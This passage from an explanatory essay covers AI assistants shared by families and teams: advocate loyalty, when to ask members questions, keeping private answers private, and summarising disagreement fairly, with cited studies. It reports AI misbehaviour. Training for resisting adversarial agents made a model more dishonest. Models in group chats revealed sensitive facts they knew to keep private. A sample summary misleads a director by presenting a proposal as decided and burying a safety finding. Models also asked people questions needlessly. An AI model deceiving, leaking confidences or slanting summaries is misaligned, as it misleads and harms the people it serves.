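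Li and Shi then tried several ways of training smaller models to leak less without refusing more. The best method taught a small model to imitate a larger one that was following the seven rules. After one round, the small model leaked less and also refused less, but in repeated runs neither gain was distinguishable from chance. Further rounds never beat the first on both counts, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies, made it refuse more. No version combined few leaks with few refusals, and Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off is structural, though their evidence shows only that these methods didn't avoid it. They do point to a similar trade-off at a much larger scale, which suggests that an advocate's loyalty can conflict with its honesty as well as its usefulness. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents,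 and found that this contributed to dishonesty. Removing that training made the next version more honest, but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

The seven rules would be a poor guide for a shared assistant. Under the first, the assistant treats the other party as a stranger it can't verify, whose urgency is a negotiating tactic. That may be sensible with a car buyer, but in the family's chat it would mean dismissing the daughter's "please can we go to the sea" as manipulation. Developers who train a model to be a loyal advocate need a way to turn that loyalty off when the model also serves the other person.

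### One agent for each member

If it is unfair for only one member to have an advocate, the group could give one to every member. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 243 people in groups of three. Players traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, and nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two could accept or decline it.

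Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could ignore the help on any turn, and other players couldn't tell whether they had used it.

Zhu and colleagues measured surplus, the value players gained by trading, as a share of the most the group could have gained. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI reached 0.537, or 0.179 per person.

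| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in group surplus, compared with no AI | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Change in surplus for players who made no proposals with AI, compared with no AI | −0.017 | +0.012 | +0.039 |

Players liked the adviser best, but their groups did best with the delegate. One reason may be that players didn't always follow the AI's suggestions. They altered 29% of the adviser's proposals, shrinking the trade more often than enlarging it, and only 31% changed an offer after hearing from the coach. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such caution may also preserve trust, which a nine-turn game among strangers doesn't reward.

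The bottom row matters most for fairness because it shows how people who did not use the AI fared. In delegate games they gained about 22% more than people in games without AI, so there is no sign that other players' agents exploited them. But the evidence is thin. Neither the group's gain nor the non-users' gain from the delegate remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Players also chose whether to use the AI, and those who declined may have been better traders. The secrecy may also have helped, since people might bargain more defensively if they knew that an AI had made the offer.

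Players in the game could also refuse any trade, so a bad offer usually did them no harm, but the daughter can't refuse the cottage and go to the sea by herself. The family's agents wouldn't be equally good either if one parent paid for a better model and the four-year-old had none. Personal agents could still help each member work out what they want and argue for it well, but a person or a shared assistant would then have to turn those arguments into one booking.

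### When it is defensible, and what to disclose

The case for favoring the person who asked is clearest when she has authority over the matter, because the assistant is then following the person who decides. Favoring her is also defensible when the output is openly hers, such as a private draft or a proposal under her name. The assistant is then acting as her advocate, and the others remain free to disagree.

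The conditions should be stricter for a shared assistant when nobody in the group has the final say. It can reasonably go ahead if nobody has expressed a conflicting wish and the group can easily undo the result. The mother's request fails the first condition because her husband and daughter have both objected in the chat. A free hold on the cottage would still be fine, since it commits nobody. Her statement that "we've decided" is enough for a calendar entry, but the assistant should check before paying a nonrefundable deposit if the chat contradicts her.

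What the assistant should disclose depends on who will read the output. In a private draft, it should tell the requester that it has only her account of what the others think. If it speaks to the others as her advocate, it should say at the start that it is doing so and that it may pass on what they tell it. In a shared output, it should state whose request it followed and which known wishes the result doesn't meet. For the cottage, that could be as short as "This follows Mum's request. It costs more than Dad wanted and isn't by the sea." The assistant should leave out anything a member told it in confidence.

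Developers will probably have to require such notes explicitly. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of conflicting instructions with no rule about which took priority. The models could identify the conflict when asked, but often didn't mention it while doing the task. They frequently favored one side, and even responses that looked like compromises could do so. Larger models may do better, but a group shouldn't have to ask whether its plan favors someone. The assistant also has to send the note before it pays, while the father can still object to the price.

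## When to ask the group first, and whom to ask

A note about whose wishes a plan overrides lets the father object before the assistant pays for the cottage, but by then the assistant has already chosen it. It could ask him before choosing. People use assistants partly to have fewer messages to deal with, though, so it helps to weigh the information a question would provide against the time people would spend answering it.

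### What a question is worth

Suppose the daughter now says she'd be happy anywhere, so the only doubt is whether her father seriously objects to the price of the cottage. The assistant puts the chance of that at 20%. The cottage (plan P) is worth 30 to the whole family if he doesn't object and 10 if he does. A campsite (plan Q) is worth 24 either way.

If the assistant doesn't ask, it books the cottage, which is worth 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 points on average, compared with 24 for the campsite. If it asks first, it can switch to the campsite whenever he objects, which raises the average to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 24 = 28.8. Asking is therefore worth up to 2.8 points, all from the one case in five where he objects and switching gains the family 14 points.

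Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this reasoning into a rule for AI agents. If *V* is the expected value of the best plan given what the agent knows, a question *q* with possible answers *y* is worth

Σ *p*(*y*) · *V*(after hearing *y*) − *V*(now).

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts once no question is worth the burden. A language model estimates the probabilities. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. Each test had one user, so the burden of a question was one person's time.

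Small changes to the family's example alter the answer a lot.

| Change to the example | Average without asking | Average after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 28.8 | 2.8 |
| Every value is ten times larger | 260 | 288 | 28 |
| The chance of an objection is 30% | 24 | 28.2 | 4.2 |
| The chance of an objection is 90% | 24 | 24.6 | 0.6 |
| The family can switch to the campsite later at a cost of 1 | 28.6 | 28.8 | 0.2 |

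Asking is more valuable when the stakes are higher, and the question takes no longer to answer. Asking is most valuable at 30%, where the two plans are equally good. At 90%, the assistant would pick the campsite anyway. If the family can easily undo the choice, asking is worth almost nothing, as long as the father notices the booking and speaks up.

The number of people interrupted matters too. Suppose reading the question is a burden of 0.5 for each person. Asking only the father is then well worth it, but posting the question in a chat of ten relatives creates a total burden of 5, more than the question can be worth, because all ten have to read it even though nine have nothing to add.

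One weakness of the calculation is that it adds everyone's benefit together. If the fall from 30 to 10 lands entirely on the father, the assistant has a reason to ask him even when the total doesn't justify it. The probabilities may also be guesswork. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a method that doesn't need them. It compares plans by regret, the most a plan could lose compared with the best alternative. The cottage could lose 14 and the campsite only 6, so this method favors the campsite. The system keeps asking questions until the worst possible loss is acceptable or further questions would be too burdensome. This cautious method suits an assistant that has no idea how likely an objection is.

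### When no answer would change the plan

An assistant can be unsure what people want and still know what to do. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group choosing an apartment when the assistant is missing one detail of the members' preferences. If the same apartment is best whatever the detail turns out to be, the assistant should go ahead. If the detail would change the choice, it should ask. If no apartment meets both the budget and the commute limit, asking about taste won't help, and the assistant should propose the smallest permitted change to those limits.

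The same test works for the group's goal. The members may never have said whether they want the highest total benefit or the best result for whoever does worst, but they don't need to if one apartment is best by both measures.

Li and colleagues built 4,320 tasks in matched pairs. In one task of each pair the assistant should act, and in the other it should ask or propose a change. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 93% of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors came on tasks where it should have acted, as did 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551. The prompts caused part of the problem. On a separate set of pairs, spelling out what a full response must contain raised the share that GPT-6 Astra got entirely right from 77% to 98%. The tasks list every possible preference, unlike a real family chat, but the results suggest that current models are more likely to bother people needlessly than to miss a question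 they should have asked.

The answer may also already be in last week's messages or a shared calendar. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out how long an agent should keep looking. If there is a 50% chance that the records hold the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. The chance drops to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, because each failure makes it more likely that nobody wrote the answer down. At some point, the agent does better to ask than to search again.

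### Whom to ask, and in what order

In a large group, the assistant also has to work out whom to ask. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduces a test of this called PeopleJoin. Each task is set in a fictitious organization of up to 20 people, who each hold different documents. A language model plays these people, and one of them gives the assistant a request. The assistant can search short, sometimes misleading descriptions of what the others know, and message them one at a time.

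The test has 500 questions about data and 200 requests for a summary drawn from several people's documents. In a quarter of the questions, two people each hold half of a table. In 22%, the person who seems to have the information can only name someone else who has it. In 9%, nobody has it.

On the questions, the best assistant, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, scored 54.8 out of 100. It contacted 89% of the people it needed, but only 61% of those it contacted were needed. An assistant that sent everyone the user's question once scored 34.6 and exchanged more messages (11.4 per task instead of 9.0). An assistant that messaged no colleagues scored 19.2.

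Jhamtani and colleagues then read 40 of the best assistant's imperfect answers:

- In 30%, it missed someone relevant and gave a wrong answer.
- In 25%, it worded its question badly or too narrowly, and people concluded that they had nothing to offer.
- In 20%, it missed someone and told the user that it couldn't get everything.
- In 10%, it failed to use its tools properly, for example by never searching for people.

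In 38% of the failures examined on the summaries, the assistant didn't ask a follow-up question when one person had several relevant documents. In another 38%, it lost track of the task, sometimes because a colleague's remark distracted it.

The models are old by now, so their scores are a poor guide to current assistants. The kinds of failure are more useful, and the simulation alone doesn't explain them, since results were similar when a human played one of the colleagues. However, PeopleJoin is about collecting facts that colleagues already have, such as a sales table, and the father may not know what he thinks of the cottage until someone asks.

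When asking about preferences, it makes sense to start with the person most likely to rule a plan out. Suppose the group can choose the cottage only if the father agrees to it and the grandfather agrees to feed the cat. The father has a 40% chance of refusing, and the grandfather has a 10% chance. If the assistant asks the father first, it needs 1.6 questions on average, because it can skip the grandfather when the father refuses. If it asks the grandfather first, it needs 1.9. If each of them takes a day to reply and the price goes up tomorrow, it should ask both at once.

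An assistant that follows this rule will tend to skip people whose answers it thinks it can predict. Those predictions are least reliable for members who rarely write anything, so it should occasionally ask one of them even when it expects a yes.

The narrow wording that failed in PeopleJoin could fail here too. "Is $1,400 all right for the cottage?" is quick to answer, but a father who hates lakes might say yes without mentioning the lake. Adding "or is there anything that would rule it out?" takes him a few more seconds and gives him a chance to bring it up. The assistant should put related questions in one message unless the first answer may make the others unnecessary.

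A limit on questions also helps. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an agent a fixed number of optional questions for one user and counts demanding or avoidable ones as more burdensome. *Query-Based Committee Selection* (2026) applies a similar idea to elections by limiting the total attention that questions can require from voters. A family or team needs a limit for each member as well as a total. Otherwise the assistant will keep asking whoever replies fastest, and that person will do most of the work and have most of the influence.

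### Acting on a stated assumption

The assistant can act on its best guess instead of asking, and say what it assumed: "I've put a free hold on the cottage, assuming $1,400 is all right. If it isn't, tell me by Friday and I'll hold the campsite instead."

Whether acting on a stated assumption is better than asking first depends mostly on whether the person affected will correct a mistake. Suppose that switching later subtracts 1 and asking the father subtracts 0.5. Asking gives 28.8 − 0.5 = 28.3. Acting on the assumption gives 28.6 if he is certain to object when he minds, but only 27.3 if there is an even chance that he misses the message or lets it go. The two options are equal when the chance that he objects if he minds is just under 90%, so the assistant should address the message to him by name and not leave the assumption among the details of an itinerary. Even then, he has to overturn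 a plan his wife likes, which is harder than answering a neutral question.

The assistant also needs a policy for when someone doesn't reply. If the father is silent, he may agree, or he may not have seen the question. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent can do other work while it waits for an answer, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer elsewhere. An agent with plenty of other work can therefore do better by asking early, since the person can answer in the meantime. In 864 simulated sets of tasks, a planning method that uses these ideas cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with standard rules for when to ask. But the model assumes one busy person who always answers correctly in the end, and real groups include people who never answer.

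If the choice is easy to undo, the assistant can announce a deadline and a default, then go ahead. If it isn't, the assistant shouldn't treat silence as consent. It can send one reminder and then ask the decider, or, if there is no decider, choose a plan that nobody would hate. It should stop waiting for an answer that couldn't change the plan. Under *Ask Less, Ask Better*, an agent that has used up its questions proceeds without further input. That is reasonable for one user's errand, but an assistant shouldn't spend the father's money just because it has run out of questions.

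### Choosing the moment in a group chat

In a private chat, the assistant replies when someone writes to it. In *Multi-User Chat Assistant (MUCA)*, Mao, Ting and colleagues point out that an assistant in a group must also decide when to speak and to whom. Their system reviews the conversation every few messages and chooses among several moves, including prompting a quiet member and saying nothing.

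In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how people decide whether to speak in a group. They had 24 people chat in groups of three, then review each conversation and explain why they had spoken or held back. Participants mentioned relevance most often (77 times), but they also considered whether information was missing (33), whether others were getting a fair chance to speak (33) and whether a remark would fit the flow (30). They mentioned urgency only 14 times.

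Their system copies this process. After each message or a ten-second pause, the assistant drafts several possible remarks, lists reasons for and against each, and scores each remark from 1 to 5. It speaks only if a score passes a threshold, and a separate threshold governs interruptions. More than 82% of the time, participants preferred it to a system that predicted who would speak next. They were judging how natural social conversations felt, so the result doesn't show that groups make better decisions with it.

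Timing is still hard for models. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents PITCH, a benchmark built from 35 unscripted group chats in which 89 people discussed research or planned trips and events. Participants then wrote 384 messages that an assistant could usefully have added, and marked where each one belonged. They often disagreed about the ideal moment, but for 77% of the messages there was a stretch of the chat that everyone found acceptable.

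Fifteen models then had to place the messages. When they could read the finished conversation, they chose a moment that at least one participant considered ideal 58% of the time. When they had to decide live, they did so only 19% of the time. Of their live placements, 46% came before anyone wanted the message and just 1% came too late. Hindsight explains part of that gap, and the participants had it too. People from outside the groups who also had to decide live did only a little better, at 24%, with 40% of their placements too early. In the reasoning that Wang, Yu and colleagues could inspect, 93% of the models' justifications for speaking were about relevance, and the models explicitly weighed waiting in only 0.14%.

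The messages in PITCH were facts, but waiting is probably even more useful with a question, because someone may answer it before the assistant asks. If the family is still listing places, the assistant can wait a few messages before asking about the budget, in case the father brings it up, but it has to ask before the mother is about to pay.

### Answering in front of others

A quiet member who is prompted in the group chat may not give an honest answer. Psychologists since Solomon Asch in the 1950s have found that people who are outnumbered often agree aloud while disagreeing in private. The pressure grows as the majority increases to about three people and then levels off, so even a small team can produce it. Even among equals, whoever answers first influences the rest.

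An assistant can reduce this by asking everyone separately before it shows anyone's answer, but members who answer privately can exaggerate what they want without anyone challenging them. More boldly, the assistant could argue the minority's case itself. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a system that lets a member who disagrees message the AI privately. The AI then rewords the objection and posts it to the group as its own opinion.

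When the same team tested the idea, it backfired. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), 96 people in Korea worked in groups of four on decisions such as whom to promote. Three played seniors and one played a junior, who believed the seniors' evaluation would affect the junior's pay. Every group held one discussion without AI and another with it. In half the groups, the AI raised counterarguments of its own. In the other half, it also relayed the junior's private messages, a feature only the junior knew about.

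| Juniors' average ratings (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

Juniors typed more when the AI relayed their messages, but the increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The interviews suggest why they felt worse. Seniors found the AI easy to ignore ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"), so juniors watched the group dismiss their ideas and couldn't defend them without revealing that the ideas were theirs. The AI also spoke only once every eight messages, which made it hard to raise a point in time.

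Only a dozen juniors used the relay, and all of them were playing a role, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Disguising a person's view as the AI's failed, and it also deceives the rest of the group, but the experiment doesn't count against asking people privately. An assistant could instead ask all four members privately and report that "one of you prefers the other candidate". The seniors would then know that a colleague held the view. In a group of four they might also guess who, as Lee and colleagues note of anonymous feedback in small groups generally. The assistant should therefore tell people before they answer what it will pass on and whether others could work out the source.

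### Using a private answer without exposing it

Once people have answered the assistant privately, it has to keep their answers private when it writes for the whole group. Chen and colleagues list exposing stored data to other users as one effect of sharing a single-user assistant, and a group reply can expose such data to everyone at once.

In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 562 generated workplace chats in which an assistant speaks for one employee. The assistant has notes from that employee's earlier conversations, which include both practical constraints and sensitive facts on subjects such as health or immigration status. At the end of each chat, a colleague asks the assistant a work question. A second model judges whether the reply states or strongly implies the sensitive fact, and whether it uses the constraints.

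The researchers compared group chats with private ones by changing who would see the reply. In both cases the assistant had a note that its user didn't want the recipients to have the sensitive information. They also tested group chats without the note, and with strict privacy instructions.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks in one-to-one chats, with the note | 10% | 14% |
| Leaks in group chats, with the note | 23% | 27% |
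| Leaks in group chats, without the note | 39% | 49% |
| Leaks in group chats, with strict instructions | 9% | 9% |
| Useful replies in group chats, without the note | 75% | 82% |
| Useful replies in group chats, with strict instructions | 66% | 66% |

Four of the five smaller models also leaked more in group chats, and all five leaked in more than half of them. Follow-up tests suggested that the smallest models often lost track of who was in the conversation. The stronger ones often correctly identified what the group shouldn't learn and then revealed it anyway, so a model that can explain a privacy rule won't necessarily follow it. The chats were synthetic and the assistant worked for one person, so the rates may differ for an assistant shared by a family, though a shared assistant holds several people's secrets.

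Ruzzetti and colleagues count a reply as useful if it applies a constraint, even if it doesn't give the reason. Suppose the father tells the assistant privately that his employer may cut his hours. The assistant can limit its suggestions to holidays under $1,000. He has already said openly that the family should spend less, so the limit reveals nothing new.

This gets harder when the constraint is unusual. Suppose a team of five is planning a day out, and one member has told the assistant in confidence that she is pregnant. Leaving out rafting would attract little notice, but leaving out the sauna and the sushi restaurant as well would make the reason almost obvious, even though each omission looks innocent by itself. And if the other four have all said they want to go rafting, they will know it was dropped because of her.

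A looser plan might help in that case, though separating the reason from the plan won't. The assistant could keep the rafting, add a riverside walk for anyone who prefers it, and pick a restaurant with a long menu. If someone asks why it added the walk, it can truthfully say that not everyone enjoys rafting. It shouldn't falsely claim that the river is closed or the rafting is fully booked. If no plan both suits her and protects her secret, the assistant should ask her which she would rather give up before it posts anything.

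## Showing disagreement in summaries and shared documents

Often a group wants the assistant only to report where everyone stands, not to propose a plan yet. If the report is distorted, readers who act on it can settle a dispute that the members had left open.

Suppose five colleagues at a company that makes heated blankets are discussing when to launch a new model. Marta proposes March 3, because shops have reserved shelf space for that week. Owen and Luis agree, and Owen writes eleven messages about the advertising. Devi writes that March 3 is fine if Hanna is happy with the tests. Hanna, who runs the tests, reports that she left 40 blankets folded and switched on overnight, and that two of the controllers got hot enough to soften their plastic cases. She expects to know the cause by February 24. Luis replies that the test equipment was probably at fault. Their director, Ruth, who sets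 launch dates, hasn't read the thread and asks the assistant to summarize it.

### How a summary misleads without a false sentence

A poor summary might read:

> The plan is to launch the heated blanket on March 3, and the date has broad support. Shops have reserved shelf space for that week, and the advertising starts then too. Some questions about the controller came up, and testing continues.

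The assistant could defend every sentence. Marta did propose that plan, four out of five people is broad support, and Hanna is still testing. But Ruth would probably conclude that her team has settled the date and that there are no serious obstacles.

"The plan is" presents a proposal as a decision, although only Ruth can set the date. "Broad support" makes a contested view sound mostly agreed. Software can also overstate agreement by design. In the experiment where an AI relayed juniors' objections, Lee and colleagues had a model summarize the group's "consensus", which they defined as a position held by at least two of the four participants. By that definition, a group split two against two has two opposite consensuses. This did little harm in the experiment, because the AI used the summary only to find points to question, but a director would take "consensus" to mean that the group agreed.

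The phrase "broad support" also hides a difference between speakers, because it groups Devi, who attached a condition, with people who attached none. Chen and colleagues describe a worse version of this mistake, in which an assistant treats another person's speech as its main user's own input.

The last sentence almost entirely leaves out the minority's view. It omits Hanna's name and the two overheated controllers, and "some questions" could refer to a fault as minor as a loose button. The shops and the advertising get more space than the controllers, mainly because Owen wrote eleven messages about the advertising.

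A summary also can't include what nobody said. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Groups with GPT-4o as a facilitator shared more information because their least engaged members participated more. If Devi has doubts that she hasn't mentioned, the assistant needs to draw them out before it writes anything.

### A procedure and a better summary

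The assistant can avoid most of these distortions by working through five steps before it writes:

1. **Separate decisions from proposals.** A matter is decided only if the decider has settled it or the group has followed its own procedure.
2. **Attribute each position to whoever holds it**, with any conditions they attached.
3. **State how many people hold each position**, and out of how many. Silence doesn't count as support.
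4. **Give the main reason on each side**, with the evidence for it if there is any.
5. **Name what remains to be decided**, and by whom.

For the blankets, that might produce:

> Nobody has set a launch date yet. Three of the five (Marta, Owen and Luis) want March 3, because shops have reserved shelf space and the advertising starts that week. Devi agrees if Hanna is happy with the tests, but Hanna has found a safety problem. She left 40 blankets folded and switched on overnight, and two of the controllers got hot enough to soften their cases. Luis suspects the test equipment, which nobody has checked. Hanna expects to know the cause by February 24. Ruth needs to decide whether to confirm March 3 now or wait for that result.

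The first sentence prevents Ruth from mistaking a proposal for a decision. The count falls from four to three, with Devi's condition next to it, so Ruth can see that the support depends partly on the tests. Hanna's finding now includes numbers, so Ruth can judge how serious it is. The summary doesn't describe Hanna as opposing March 3, because she hasn't said that. Her answer could arrive a week before the launch, and the disagreement may turn out smaller than it looks. The summary also includes Luis's explanation, marked as a guess.

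Hanna gets a good deal of space for one person out of five, which may look like false balance, presenting a weak claim as the equal of a well-supported one. Counting supporters helps with a launch date, which is partly a matter of preference, but it doesn't show whether a controller will overheat. For a factual claim, the assistant should report the evidence. Suppose Luis finds a broken thermostat in the test equipment, and 200 more blankets then pass. If Hanna still thinks they are dangerous, the summary should include her view along with the result of the second test. "Opinions differ on safety" would then mislead Ruth in the other direction, by making the blankets seem more dangerous than the evidence suggests.

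Ruth may also object that she asked for a summary and got a whole paragraph. A shorter one is possible:

> There is no launch date yet. Three of five people want March 3 and a fourth agrees if the tests are satisfactory, but 2 of 40 controllers overheated. Hanna expects to know why by February 24.

This version is shorter than the poor summary. It leaves out the shops and the advertising, which Ruth can look up. When space is tight, the assistant should cut background before it cuts a condition, a count or a safety problem.

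### Measuring whether a summary is fair

Researchers have mostly studied fairness in summaries of reviews, tweets and debates, where they can label who holds which view. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares two shares for each group *k*, such as the people who gave a product one star: the group's share of the original text, *p*(*k*), and the share of the summary that reflects what the group wrote, *q*(*k*). Software estimates *q*(*k*) by matching words or meanings.

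Under *ratio fairness*, *q* should match *p*. Under *equal fairness*, every group gets the same share, however much it wrote. Zhang and colleagues used ratio fairness in their tests and counted a summary as unfair if, for any group,

*q*(*k*) < 0.8 · *p*(*k*).

The proportion of summaries that fail is the *binary unfair rate*. A second measure, the *unfair error rate*, shows how large the shortfalls are. With *r* groups, it is

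(1/*r*) · Σ max(0, *p*(*k*) − *q*(*k*)).

One study tested nine models on six collections of text. GPT-4's summaries were unfair about 75% of the time for Amazon reviews and 39% of the time for Yelp reviews. The average shortfalls were 5.5 and 3.7 percentage points, so many summaries failed by a modest margin. Human-written summaries were less fair than GPT-3.5's by two of the three matching methods. By the third, the two were close on Amazon reviews, and GPT-3.5 did somewhat worse on Yelp reviews. In tests with GPT-3.5, three-sentence summaries were fairer than one- or five-sentence ones.

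These measures would miss much of what is wrong with the poor summary of the blanket discussion. Suppose Hanna wrote a tenth of the thread. About a quarter of the poor summary concerns her controllers, which is more than the tenth she would get under ratio fairness and the fifth she would get if all five people had equal space. Only a rule that gave each side half the space would detect a problem, and that rule would be absurd in a dispute about spelling. The measures count how much text a view gets, but Ruth also needs to know what the view is.

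When a team gets a summary every week, small biases can add up. If the assistant slightly neglects the testers every time, each summary looks acceptable while their influence shrinks. If it instead neglects the testers one week and the marketers the next, each summary is unfair, but neither group loses out consistently. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) measures both kinds of unfairness. It estimates how well a summary covers each document compared with the average document. *Equal Coverage* averages these differences for each group within one summary, drops the sign, and then averages across groups. *Coverage Parity* does the same after pooling the documents from many summaries, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out. A score of zero is perfect on both measures.

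Li and colleagues trained three small models to prefer fairer summaries. For Llama 3.1, training mostly removed the consistent lean across summaries (Coverage Parity improved from 1.30 to 0.50) but left individual summaries nearly as uneven as before (Equal Coverage improved only from 5.14 to 4.53). Human judges compared 30 pairs of summaries, each with one from this method and one from a standard training method, and found the new method's summary fairer in 18 pairs and the standard method's fairer in 9.

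### Which views go missing

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten public questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then judged an AI summary on qualities including how well it represented that opinion. A small model trained on those judgments then scored summaries from 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1.

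They then gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented the people who said yes less well than it represented everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. A gap of 0.08 is substantial on this scale because the best and worst of the 18 models were 0.07 apart in overall score, but it's hard to say how much of it a reader would notice.

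The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as one that linked tariffs to conversations about race. Summaries represented these less well too, but fewer than 10% of the people in the two minorities belonged to both. Many who felt outnumbered had written fairly ordinary opinions, often in hesitant language. An assistant that only looks for rare ideas will miss these people, and one that gives more weight to confident statements will represent them even less well.

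A summary can also omit a view because of when someone expressed it. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize European Parliament debates. The models tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and they represented speeches in languages other than English less faithfully. They represented parties left of center better than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish omission from misrepresentation because they need different corrections. They also point out that common automatic scores can be high even when a summary reverses a speaker's position, since most of the words still match.

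### Working out positions before writing

Telling a model to be fair has had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a definition of fairness to the instructions cut GPT-3.5's unfair rate on tweets about a drug from 51% to 47%. Asking for equal attention to every speaker made no difference in the parliamentary debates. Li and colleagues found that a fairness prompt made summaries more even but noticeably less accurate and relevant for two of their three models.

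Splitting the work into steps has worked better. Cunningham and colleagues had each model fill in a form for every speech, recording the issue, position, argument, proposal and a few quotations. The model then wrote the summary from the forms. For all five models, this significantly reduced the disadvantage of speaking in the middle, but the differences between parties and languages remained.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) went further by using ordinary code, rather than the writing model, to reconcile opinions. A model first turned each film review into a list of judgments, such as "plot good, pacing bad". The code then found the overall set of judgments with the smallest total distance from the individual lists, and a model put that set into words. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries from 1 to 10,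 partly on how clearly they showed where critics disagreed.

| Score for showing disagreement | Model reconciles the reviews while writing | Code reconciles them first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.4 | 6.7 |

The extra step greatly improved the two Llama models' scores but barely changed the Qwen models' scores, and GPT-5 scored 6.7 without it. Capable models may therefore not need it for film reviews. The scores are rough, since *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found only weak correlations, below 0.4, between the off-the-shelf models it tested and human judges of summaries. The method also produces a compromise verdict, which suits a paragraph about a film but not Ruth's summary, where "the team has mixed views on March 3" would hide what she needs to know. An assistant for a team should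 use the first half of the method, listing who thinks what, and keep the positions separate.

Some evidence specifically supports counting, the third step of the procedure. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) wrote prompts that direct a model's attention to how often each opinion occurs, and the resulting summaries were fairer, especially with larger models. In a thread of five people, the assistant can simply count how many hold each opinion.

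### Who corrects the record

Even a careful assistant will get some members' positions wrong, and the members have to notice the errors. *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues, 2023) studied how people correct AI recaps of meetings. Seven Microsoft employees each loaded the transcript of one of their own recent meetings into a prototype. It produced a short list of highlights and tasks, and a longer account in "chapters" that users could expand to see the transcript.

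Four participants noticed that the system had used the wrong pronoun for them, which happened more often with non-Western names, but they still found the recaps useful for remembering what had happened. One said of the chapters, "Even though there are errors, I can try to make sense of this." Someone who attended the meeting can use their memory of it to make sense of a flawed recap, but Ruth has no memory of the thread to check the summary against.

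The highlights lost some of the reasoning. One participant's group had argued at length about which dataset to use and chosen the smaller one, and the notes contained nothing about it. The chapters preserved more of the discussion, but finding the decisions in them took longer. An assistant could offer both, with a few lines at the top and the arguments one click below.

Six of the seven people were comfortable adding or editing notes even when they didn't clearly remember the meeting. They were more careful about deleting. "I might delete something that is important to others," one explained. Five wanted to edit the notes together so that everyone could see the changes.

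The study had only seven participants, most of them in small research meetings, so its counts are weak evidence about offices in general. The prototype's models are also far weaker than current ones, so its error rate is out of date. People still misremember discussions, though, so a shared record needs some protection against confident edits from people who half remember. Each position in the summary can link to the message it came from. Hanna should be able to correct the summary of her view, and she should see any change someone else makes to it. Only Ruth, as the decider, should be able to change "proposed" to "decided".

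One drawback of attaching names is that Hanna may find it harder to back down once the summary identifies her as the person delaying the launch, and Luis may feel obliged to defend his guess about the equipment. People may also say less in the first place. In a staff survey for *AutoMeet* (2025), a trial of automated minutes in automotive engineering, most of the 41 respondents would agree to have meetings recorded to produce minutes. When asked for reasons against it, four said that recording inhibits open discussion and creative ideas. This evidence is indirect because the question was about recording rather than names.

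The assistant can limit the problem by naming people only where the reader needs to know who they are. Ruth will want to question Hanna about the controllers, so the summary should include Hanna's name. Ruth doesn't need names for the date preference, so "Three of five want March 3" is enough. The summary should also be dated and easy to update, so that people who change their minds don't seem to be contradicting the minutes.

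Even an accurate summary may do little to make group members feel heard. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three allocated money to charities. Members of groups whose AI facilitator summarized the discussion rated how heard they felt at 4.4 on average, compared with 4.5 in groups without AI. The main beneficiaries of a fair summary are probably people who weren't in the discussion.

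### Working with one assistant or several

Group members have more room to dispute an assistant's output when they see it together. Xu, Kharrufa and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Agent and Collaborative Space*, observed and interviewed 27 university students working in small groups. When students worked at the same time and shared the AI, its replies served as a common memory and as contributions the group could negotiate over. When they worked at different times, they usually consulted it alone and brought the results to the group later, which left less room for negotiation.

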